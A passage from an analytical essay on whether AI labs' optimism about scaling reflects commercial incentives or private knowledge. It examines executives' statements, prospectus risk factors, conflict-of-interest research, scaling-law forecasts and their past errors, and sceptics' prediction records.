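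A company can also mislead without exaggerating or deceiving itself, by publishing only its good results. Turner and colleagues (2008) measured this among antidepressant makers, who had to register their trials with the US regulator. The regulator judged 38 of the 74 registered trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials it did not judge positive, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Doctors who relied on the journals would have thought that 94 percent of trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51 percent. Nobody can make the same check on AI companies, because no regulator keeps a complete register of training runs.

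Selective publication alone would make company employees, who see every result, less optimistic than outsiders, who see only the successes. It could explain why investors or the public expect too much, but not why lab researchers expect more than academics do, unless academics have learned to discount what companies publish.

### Whether statements follow business position

If commercial interests drive optimism about scaling, the strongest claims should come from firms that sell only AI and need outside money to build it. OpenAI is one such firm, and its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, is another, since it earns nearly all of its revenue from AI tools.

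When Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appeared together at Davos in January 2026, Amodei suggested that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of what software engineers do. Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50 percent and thought one or two breakthroughs might still be missing. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, while in natural science someone may have to run an experiment to test an idea.

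Their business positions could explain the contrast. Google can pay for DeepMind's research out of its advertising revenue, while Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round three weeks after Davos. But Google sells computing power and owns part of Anthropic, so it would profit if investors believed Amodei. Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist, had also long thought that AI would need ideas beyond scaling. The two men differ less from each other than either does from the typical academic, since even Hassabis's estimate of a 50 percent chance by 2030 is far more optimistic than the forecasts in most surveys of outside researchers, allowing for differences in definition.

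Microsoft offers a better test because its contract with OpenAI changed. Until October 2025 the contract restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently, and Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A new contract in October allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, and within two weeks it announced a superintelligence team. The timing suggests that contracts influence how a company talks about AGI. It is weaker evidence of what Microsoft's executives believed, because the company could not have announced such a team earlier whatever they thought. Nadella remained measured, and warned at Davos in January 2026 that AI would lose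 the "social permission" to use scarce energy if it did not prove useful.

Amazon and Nvidia supply computing, and their claims mostly suit that business. In his April 2025 shareholder letter, Amazon's Andy Jassy predicted that generative AI would "reinvent virtually every customer experience we know", which implies a great deal of computing but not AGI. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, told the company's developer conference in March 2025 that AI needed "easily a hundred times more" computation than people had thought a year earlier. In January 2026 he dismissed the idea that an all-powerful "God AI" was close. Nvidia benefits from the first claim, and the second does it no harm and may even help it argue against restrictions on chip sales.

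A well-known sceptical paper came from Apple, which has spent far less on AI than its peers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed when puzzles passed a certain level of difficulty. Critics replied that some failures came from limits on answer length and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Apple's management was not sceptical about AI in general. In August 2025 Tim Cook, then its chief executive, reportedly told staff that the AI revolution was as big as the internet or bigger.

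Meta fits the pattern least well. It pays for its AI with advertising revenue and rents out little computing power, so it had less need to impress investors with talk of AGI. Yet Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", even though his own chief AI scientist, LeCun, had doubts about scaling. Zuckerberg was offering researchers enormous pay packages at the time and may have wanted to impress them. That is plausible, but it is easy to find an interest that explains any statement after the fact. Altman, who had the strongest motive to encourage investors, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI.

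What the eight firms emphasise in their statements matches their business positions fairly closely, but their optimism about AGI matches less closely. Even a perfect match would not show whether the beliefs or the business positions came first. Amodei co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper before founding Anthropic, whose plans depend on scaling. Apple may have spent little because its managers doubted that spending more would pay off. Both companies' positions could have resulted from beliefs, as the selection explanation would predict.

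### What companies tell investors under legal liability

A company that exaggerates in an interview risks embarrassment, but if it makes a material misstatement in a prospectus, buyers of the shares can sue without proving that it meant to deceive them. If executives were knowingly exaggerating, one would expect them to make weaker claims in prospectuses than in interviews.

Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 filing to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The commercial risks have more to do with scaling than the best-known warnings, which concern catastrophe. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash or in default, because customers pay according to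 use while much of the infrastructure cost is fixed. Anthropic also cautions that the differences between advanced models may narrow, making it harder to recover the cost of training them.

Meta's statements show the same contrast. In its annual report for 2024, the company warned that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". Six months later, Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was in sight.

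These warnings don't show what executives privately believe, however. Companies face legal penalties for omitting a risk but hardly ever for including one, so their lawyers add everything they can think of. The risk section therefore leans towards pessimism, just as other incentives make interviews lean towards optimism. Even so, SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026), a guest column, objects that the 88 risk factors omit the possibility that each unit of AI output will cost more as the company grows.

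Anthropic kept its ambitious plan in the document, which is more informative. On thezvi's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Including the plan is some evidence against deliberate exaggeration, because managers who privately thought it hopeless would be taking a serious legal risk by presenting it to investors. But Anthropic says it must close the loop without promising that it will, so the legal risk of being too hopeful is small.

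### How far funding shifts conclusions in medicine and finance

Research on conflicts of interest in other fields gives some idea of how large an effect to expect. The fullest evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of independent studies favour a drug, about 64 percent of sponsored ones would. The usual signs of poor method did not explain the difference, and sponsored studies were slightly better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. Sponsors can influence results in less visible ways, such as comparing their drug with a weak competitor or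 not publishing unfavourable results.

If working for a lab had the same proportional effect on agreement that existing methods can produce AGI, the 27 percent that Field found among researchers would become about 36 percent. This is only a rough guide, because a drug study is very different from an opinion about AGI, and a lab employee may have far more at stake than a doctor with a research grant. But it suggests that a bias of ordinary size would leave most lab staff unconvinced. If nearly all of them are convinced, then either the bias is much stronger in AI or there is another cause, such as selection or private information.

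Studies of stock analysts are more relevant here because analysts make forecasts. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) examined companies that had recently gone public. Shares recommended by analysts at the bank that had sold them did worse than shares recommended by other analysts. If the bank's analysts had benefited from knowing the company better, their recommendations should have done better, so in this setting the evidence favored incentives over private information as the explanation. The finding bears directly on what analysts say about Anthropic, whose offering involved more than 20 banks.

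Lin and McNichols (1998) found that the bias depends on the kind of forecast. Analysts whose banks had done business with a company gave it more favourable recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts than other analysts did, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. Earnings forecasts can be checked within months, and an analyst who gets them wrong loses credibility. If lab leaders behave similarly, they should be fairly reliable about the next model and least reliable about AGI, which has no agreed definition and no set date for checking forecasts.

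The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the medical reviewers could compare sponsored trials with independent ones, but almost nobody outside industry can train a frontier model. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies therefore produce most of the evidence on scaling and employ many of the people who could judge it.

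Technology companies also fund academics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared this funding with the tobacco industry's and examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. Just over half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. Most academics surveyed still doubt that scaling is enough, although industry funding should have made them more sympathetic to the companies' views. Either the money has little effect on their views about scaling or they would be even more sceptical without it.

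### Outsiders' interests and the calls to slow down

Outside researchers also have interests. A professor who cannot afford a large training run gains if the field decides that new ideas matter more than compute, because she can supply ideas. So does a researcher whose start-up is building an alternative to language models. Well-known critics have reputations to protect. Thezvi reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, said there was not "a chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet its financial projections. Being wrong would embarrass him, as it would Amodei. Sceptics have much less money at stake, but the lawsuit experiment suggests that even a small stake can change how people read evidence.

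Defenders of the labs can also point to times when the labs seem to have acted against their own interests. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his argument that the risk of disaster could fall greatly "if slowing down bought us even an extra year or two". *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models and said that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure.

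Labs also held back models in 2026, which costs them money. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. At its second-quarter revenue of about $11 billion, that share would be nearly $9 billion. With rivals so close behind, many customers, though not all, could leave if a new model came out a few months late. Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss on principle, as it did in a dispute unrelated to scaling. After it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

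Critics reply that warnings also serve as advertising. A product that might threaten humanity must be very powerful, and investors may notice the power more than the threat. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel called this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a technology's promotional claims but treats them as dangers. Others suspect that companies want to burden competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might fall behind.

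The terms of the September proposal give the critics some support. According to thezvi, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If every lab slowed down together, the leaders would keep their positions and spend less on compute, and newcomers might find it harder to catch up. Amodei also has an honest reason to ask for a joint slowdown, since a lab that stopped alone would leave the frontier to less careful competitors. There would be clear evidence against the commercial reading only if a lab slowed down while its rivals did not.

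The calls are also better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. Amodei's argument for slowing down assumes that models will soon become dangerously capable, which is the same optimism about progress that the incentive explanation is meant to explain. If he is willing to lose money over that belief, he probably holds it sincerely. He could still have formed it under the influence of his career, colleagues and shareholding, or because Anthropic's unpublished results support it.

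## What scaling experiments show and what companies keep private

Unpublished results can justify a lab's optimism only if they reveal something about future models that outsiders cannot work out themselves. Scaling laws are the most likely source of such knowledge, because labs use them to forecast the results of large training runs before paying for them. Labs have published a few of these forecasts, and outsiders have rechecked some of the laws behind them, which gives a rough idea of how informative the unpublished forecasts might be.

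### How a lab forecasts a training run

A lab first trains a series of small models, using the data and methods it plans to use for the large one. It records each model's loss and training compute and fits a curve to the results. A common formula for the curve is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute the lab used, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it falls as compute grows. The lab extends the curve to the compute of the planned run to predict the loss, then compares the prediction with the actual loss after the run. A poor match means either that something went wrong in training or that the curve does not hold at that size.

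Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's best model has a reducible loss of 0.50 and the lab plans a run with 100 times as much compute. The reducible loss should then fall to 0.50 × 100^(−a). An analyst who knows that the exponent a is 0.05, give or take 0.002, predicts a loss between 0.39 and 0.40. An analyst who knows a only to within 0.02 predicts a loss between 0.36 and 0.44. Both expect the model to improve, but the second analyst can say only that the loss will fall by somewhere from 13 to 28 percent, and where it falls in that range could decide whether the run is worth the money.

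Using the wrong formula can distort an extrapolation more than an imprecise exponent does. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists exponents from earlier studies. Nearly all are about 0.05 when researchers fit a curve without an irreducible term, while a formula with that term gives about 0.15 for the reducible loss. At 0.15, the reducible loss in the example would fall to 0.25 instead of 0.40. Because the total loss falls more slowly than its reducible part, the two kinds of curve can look alike over the range of the small runs, but they diverge over a long extrapolation.

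### What a lab knows that outsiders do not

Each lab fits scaling laws to its own data and methods, and outsiders can only approximate those fits. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that the choice of equation, the training setup and the optimisation method can all affect the fitted law. Most of the papers omit details needed to reproduce their results. Published laws may also come from conditions that differ from those a lab now faces. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that researchers calibrated the laws behind modern training on plentiful data that each model saw only once. A lab that runs short of new text and has to repeat old text learns from its own training runs how the scaling curve changes.

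Labs also know about their failed runs, which show where a method stops working, and their staff can use models before release. If those models are good, staff have a reason for optimism that outsiders lack.

Compute multipliers may be the most valuable secret. A compute multiplier is a change to the data, the model or the training method that gives the same result with less compute. In the formula, a multiplier of 4 has the same effect as replacing C with 4C. DeepMind's 2022 correction of OpenAI's scaling law is a now-public example. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates this multiplier at 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and at 4 for one on the scale of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. Multipliers can also combine, so a lab with three independent multipliers of 2 would get the effect of eight times its compute. An outsider who estimated the lab's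 progress by counting its chips would underestimate it.

But a multiplier does not make the curve steeper. At an exponent of 0.15, a fourfold multiplier cuts the reducible loss once, by about 19 percent, and further gains take as many doublings of compute as before. Forethought similarly points out that when an algorithm's running time grows exponentially, computer scientists do not count lowering the constant factor as great progress. To justify long-term optimism with multipliers, a lab would have to expect to keep finding new ones, which is a forecast about research as much as scaling.

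Some of this knowledge isn't in a form that a lab could publish. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by someone who trains models, is presented as an attempt to express tacit knowledge, and says that practitioners often know how to do things they don't understand well in theory. Outsiders can replicate a formula from a paper more easily than this kind of skill.

### Forecasts that labs have disclosed

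The best-known disclosure, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), is now more than three years old. It describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve with an irreducible term to the losses of models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

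The GPT-4 Technical Report is good evidence that a lab can predict a large model's loss before training it. However, its loss chart measures compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method. A rival could learn from the report that such forecasts work, but could not apply the exponent to its own models.

OpenAI also forecast a capability, the share of programming problems that GPT-4 would solve in a test called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was very accurate for the one group whose results OpenAI showed and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method works only for problems that every small model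 solves at least once in many attempts, because OpenAI could not estimate very low success rates. It therefore cannot be used to forecast performance on tasks that are beyond all the small models, and those tasks matter most to a forecast of AGI.

Later claims about pretraining have been vaguer. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training and wrote that there were no walls in sight. He gave no curve or forecast that anyone could check. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions before large training runs and hoped others would do the same. If labs published these predictions before training, outsiders could count the ones that failed as well as the ones that came true.

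More has come out about reinforcement learning, where the public knew least. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on experiments at Meta and several universities. They measured how often a model solved mathematics problems it had not trained on, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

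R(C) = R₀ + (K − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^b)

R is the share of problems solved after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. K is the value R approaches with unlimited compute, M is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to K, and b sets how steeply R rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extrapolated to 100,000. The actual results closely matched the forecast.

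That extrapolation covers a factor of 2, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. The ceiling also depends on the method. It rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. A group that had missed this detail could have concluded that reinforcement learning stops helping once a model solves about half the problems. Methods that looked better at small budgets sometimes did worse at large ones, so a lab that can afford large runs learns things that a university cannot. Khatri and colleagues complain that progress has depended on large experiments that exclude most academics.

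The curves also don't reliably show where progress will end. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits two formulas to the same training runs. One levels off, while in the other every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the observed range well. A lab with only these data could use either formula to forecast the next stretch of training, but it could not tell whether progress would level off after that. Private data of the same kind would have the same weakness unless they covered a much wider range.

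### How two leading labs got their scaling laws wrong

The track record of published scaling laws shows how far a lab can trust the curves it fits to its own experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text, and concluded that the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use only about 3.5 times more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

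DeepMind's researchers found in 2022 that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so that 100 times more compute means ten times more of each. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed their own Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had used the same compute. For two years, leading developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

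Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the error using more than 900 training runs. They reproduced OpenAI's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted to 0.73, and then changed the method step by step. The table shows the exponent after each change and the model size it implies for Chinchilla's compute budget.

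| Method | Exponent for model size | Recommended parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2020 method | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without the decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

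The learning rate is the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start (the warmup) and lower it towards the end (the decay). OpenAI had used the same long warmup for every model, so small models needed extra text to get through it. This made it look as if larger models needed relatively little additional text. A very regular curve can lead to a badly wrong recommendation. The uncorrected points here lie close to a straight line, so none of these mistakes would have stood out on a chart.

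DeepMind's correction also contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's results from the colours of the points in a published chart and repeated one of its three analyses. DeepMind's published fit for that analysis implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although its other two analyses supported about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The fit's confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that they had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them, and that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit agreed with the ratio of 20.

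The 2020 error became news again in July 2026 after Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimising language models at OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that a bug had made the original law wrong. The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn reported the claim in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* ("OpenAI collapses! Bug exposed in original scaling law, a trillion in compute wasted"). On this account, OpenAI gave every model the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens, and the falling learning rate made the models look as if they had nothing more to learn.

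Almeida's post is milder than the article about it. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) compares the two and notes that Almeida admits he also missed the problem and asks for a corrective note on the original paper. The article also claims that French is 50 to 100 times more efficient than English for training, which the same comparison traces to a reader's comment under the post.

The experiments only partly support the bug explanation. Porian and colleagues found that, at the scales they tested, training for more than 10 billion tokens was never worthwhile. By then, OpenAI's schedule would have lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent, too little to make a model seem finished. The schedule did contribute to the error, but mainly through its warmup. Wallstreetcn reports that a June 2026 review by Lilian Weng discussed what has become the mainstream explanation, that the two teams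 counted parameters differently. That fits the large effect of leaving out the last layer. Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* describes scaling laws as fundamentally about how to divide compute between model size and data, which is what the 2020 law got wrong.

These errors weaken the private-information explanation without refuting it. OpenAI had more relevant data than almost anyone and still followed a faulty recipe, so having unpublished results doesn't ensure that a lab interprets them correctly. But DeepMind knew about a multiplier of up to 4 before its competitors did, so private knowledge can be valuable. The 2020 mistake also made scaling look worse than it was, because developers could have reached the same loss with less compute, so it cannot explain why labs would be too optimistic.

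### The disappointing runs of 2024

In November 2024, press reports suggested that people inside AI labs were more pessimistic about scaling than the labs were in public. According to TIME's summary, The Information described doubts at OpenAI after an unreleased model called Orion fell short of expectations in internal tests, and Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at leading companies. But Anthropic told TIME that it had not seen "any signs of deviations from scaling laws", and Sam Altman posted that "there is no wall".

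If unpublished results explained the labs' optimism, insiders should have been at least as confident as the labs' spokespeople. The reports therefore count against the private-information explanation, though they relied on insiders' accounts, and disappointed employees may be more willing to talk to journalists. Insiders may also have been disappointed by a model that was about as good as the scaling curve predicted, because they had expected more. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told TIME that people he had spoken to at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought AI would already be able to write a PhD thesis.

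The public statements and the leaks could therefore both be accurate. Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, written that month, argued that scaling was still working at a technical level while ordinary users saw slower improvement. Anthropic's statement was about scaling laws, which describe a model's loss, and would have been true even if the new models were hardly more useful. Investors who took it as a promise of more useful models would have misunderstood it, and the company would have benefited.

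Model sizes also raised doubts about further scaling. TIME noted that Anthropic and Google had updated their medium-sized models but not their largest ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already cited downward pressure on model size as a reason for doubt. But companies also make models smaller because small models are cheaper to serve to millions of users. For this reason, Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio. Companies may therefore shift to smaller models even if larger ones would be better.

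When Altman posted, OpenAI had encouraging results that it had not yet announced. About a month later, in December 2024, it presented o3, a reasoning model that used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as its predecessor, o1, according to Khatri and colleagues. Altman may well have had these results in mind. If so, private information justified his confidence in broad scaling, even though the news about naive scaling was less encouraging at the time. Outsiders who heard only that there was no wall could not have known which kind of scaling he meant.

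### Why predicting the loss does not settle the dispute

Even if a lab could perfectly forecast the loss of every future model, Narayanan and Kapoor would object that users care about new abilities, not loss. In *AI scaling myths*, they accept that larger models have gained new abilities so far, but argue that no known regularity guarantees this will continue. Further gains depend on whether models can go beyond the tasks represented in their training data. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could cite models' poor results on tests of unfamiliar problems. Models have since improved greatly on such tests, though not only through larger pretraining runs.

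Attempts to predict downstream performance (how well a model does on tasks people care about) have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that performance followed a predictable curve on only 39 percent of the 46 tasks they examined. On the others, it fell as models grew, moved up and down, or showed no clear pattern. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* questions the figure, because two reasonable people might sort the same charts differently. A looser rule would produce a higher share. Even if the true share were 60 percent, a lab that knew its next model's loss still couldn't reliably predict how the model would do on many individual tasks.

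*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that pretraining loss predicts downstream performance, but that on some tasks performance begins to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. If a task in the worked example had a threshold at a reducible loss of 0.38, the well-informed analyst, who predicts a loss between 0.39 and 0.40, would know that the next model will just miss it. The other analyst, whose range runs from 0.36 to 0.44, could not tell. Precise private data would therefore be very useful to a lab that knew where the threshold was, which it could learn for tasks that some of its models already perform. Nobody has observed a threshold for AGI, and lower loss alone may not be enough to produce AGI.

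Defenders of scaling can reply that results on individual tasks are noisy and that an average over many tasks rises more steadily. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, shows such a rise. According to Epoch, the best score grew by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. This is good evidence against reading the 39 percent figure as a sign of haphazard progress, and it supports the capability claim for broad scaling. But the index tracks the best models over time, and their methods change too, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from adding compute to existing methods. A steady average can also hide a kind of task on which models hardly improve, and sceptics expect the obstacles to AGI to be tasks of this kind.

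### How large the advantage is and how long it lasts

Outsiders know the published scaling laws almost as precisely as the companies do. Working only from a chart, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the exponents for model size and data with a standard error of 0.02 each. Combining them gives an error of at most about 0.01 for the compute exponent, which would put their precision between that of the two analysts in the worked example. Their main disadvantage is that the result describes DeepMind's models from 2022. They would need another chart to estimate the exponents for the data and methods a lab uses now, and the lab has no obligation to publish one.

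Competitors catch up with a lab's results within months. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. General progress also erodes private advantages. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* cites a study of open models in which a team at Tsinghua University found that the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves roughly every 3.5 months. At that pace, a secret that lets a lab match a model's capability with half the parameters gives it a lead of about 3.5 months.

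Understanding takes longer to spread. Khatri and colleagues published their study of reinforcement learning about 13 months after the o1 preview. DeepMind took two years to correct OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, and academics took another two to explain the error. The academics needed models of only up to 901 million parameters because the error was already visible at that size. Universities can't use models that small to find out whether the curve bends at the frontier, so a lab has that knowledge to itself until someone else can afford a run as large.

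The four-month lag is also an imperfect measure of private knowledge. It starts when a lab releases a model, but the lab's staff may have been using the model long before then. If they see results six months before release and competitors need another four months to match them, the staff have a ten-month head start. Developers of open models can train them on a closed model's answers, which copies some of its abilities without revealing how the lab produced them.

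How much a ten-month head start matters depends on how far away AGI is. If AGI is ten years away, ten months is about one twelfth of the remaining time, which is hardly enough to explain a large disagreement. If it is two years away, ten months is more than 40 percent of the remaining time, and insiders could have excellent reasons for confidence that outsiders lack. This defence of the labs therefore works only if their short timelines are already right.

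### What unpublished data could justify

A lab with good scaling-law fits, its own multipliers and a record of accurate forecasts can justifiably be more confident than an outsider about its next training run. It can estimate the loss, and it may also be able to estimate the success rate on tasks that its models already perform sometimes. Altman described roughly this use in a 2024 interview, quoted in OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?*, when he said that at some point "you have to just look at the scaling laws" and keep going. The laws can support that decision, at least for the next step, although the 2020 error shows that they can also lead a lab to misdirect its spending.

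Scaling alone will produce AGI only if the scaling curve holds far beyond the largest run so far and lower loss brings abilities that no existing model has. Small runs provide little evidence about the first condition and almost none about the second, whether or not companies publish the results. Private evidence would be much stronger if a company had an unreleased model that could already do most of what AGI requires. Its developers would be reporting what they had seen rather than extrapolating, and outsiders could check the claim once they could test the model.

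## What forecasting records show about sceptics and believers

Outsiders can check a public prediction once its date has passed, even though they cannot see a lab's unpublished results. Believers in scaling often cite such predictions to argue that the next sceptic is probably wrong because earlier ones were. This argument holds only if sceptics have a worse record than believers and scaling caused the progress that sceptics failed to predict.

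### The argument from past surprises

The best-known source for the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method that improves with more of it eventually overtakes one that doesn't. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and similar reversals took place in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton thinks researchers repeat the mistake because building in knowledge always helps in the short term and is personally satisfying.

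Sutton's lesson supports broad scaling more than naive scaling, because he names two methods that scale, search and learning, and pretraining on human text is only one form of learning. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he questioned whether language models follow his lesson, since they depend on what people have written, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week of its publication. In *A Better Lesson*, he called Sutton's examples good but argued that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks. Vision networks, for instance, recognise an object anywhere in an image because their designers built that ability in.

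Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, applied the argument to language models after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *The Scaling Hypothesis* states the strong version: once developers have an architecture that works at any size, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train larger networks. In his explanation, a model that guesses text at random has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces the error to about 5 bits, learning words reduces it to 3 or 4, and by about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. People's error is about 0.7 bits. Much of the model's remaining error comes from mistakes in rare cases, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, so a model that matched people would need something like understanding.

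Gwern had never been fully convinced of this himself, because the useful signal might be so faint that a model would need more text than exists, or current designs might stop improving first. GPT-3 surprised him too, as he had thought further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. He accused AI researchers of having no coherent model of progress and of not learning from their failed predictions. But he also asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did, and answered "Not that I know of". As far as he knew, then, the believers had not predicted this either.

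Sam Altman said at Stanford in 2026 that researchers had slowed the field by being too confident about what scaling could not do, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He answered critics such as LeCun by suggesting that some people tie their identity to a position and can't let go of it when the data prove them wrong. At another Stanford event, in February, he recalled that many researchers thought AGI was "100 years away" when OpenAI began, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). Surveys from the period only partly support his recollection. In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but put the automation of every job about 120 years away.

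In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from the record that "you should never bet against deep learning", as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

### Twelve predictions under one rule

To compare sceptics and believers fairly, we have to score their predictions by the same rule. A prediction is right if the event it forecast happened by the deadline. It is wrong if that event did not happen by then, or if something it ruled out has happened. We don't score predictions that are too vague to be proven wrong.

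In January 2022, LeCun made one of the clearest sceptical predictions. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions when it came out in March 2023. It probably did not copy the answer from discussions of the interview, because most of its training data ended in September 2021. LeCun's broader claims are harder to check. Gamble quotes him in *AI for the Real World* as saying that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday tasks that need some common sense and planning. That prediction could be proved wrong, but it sets no date by which it could be confirmed.

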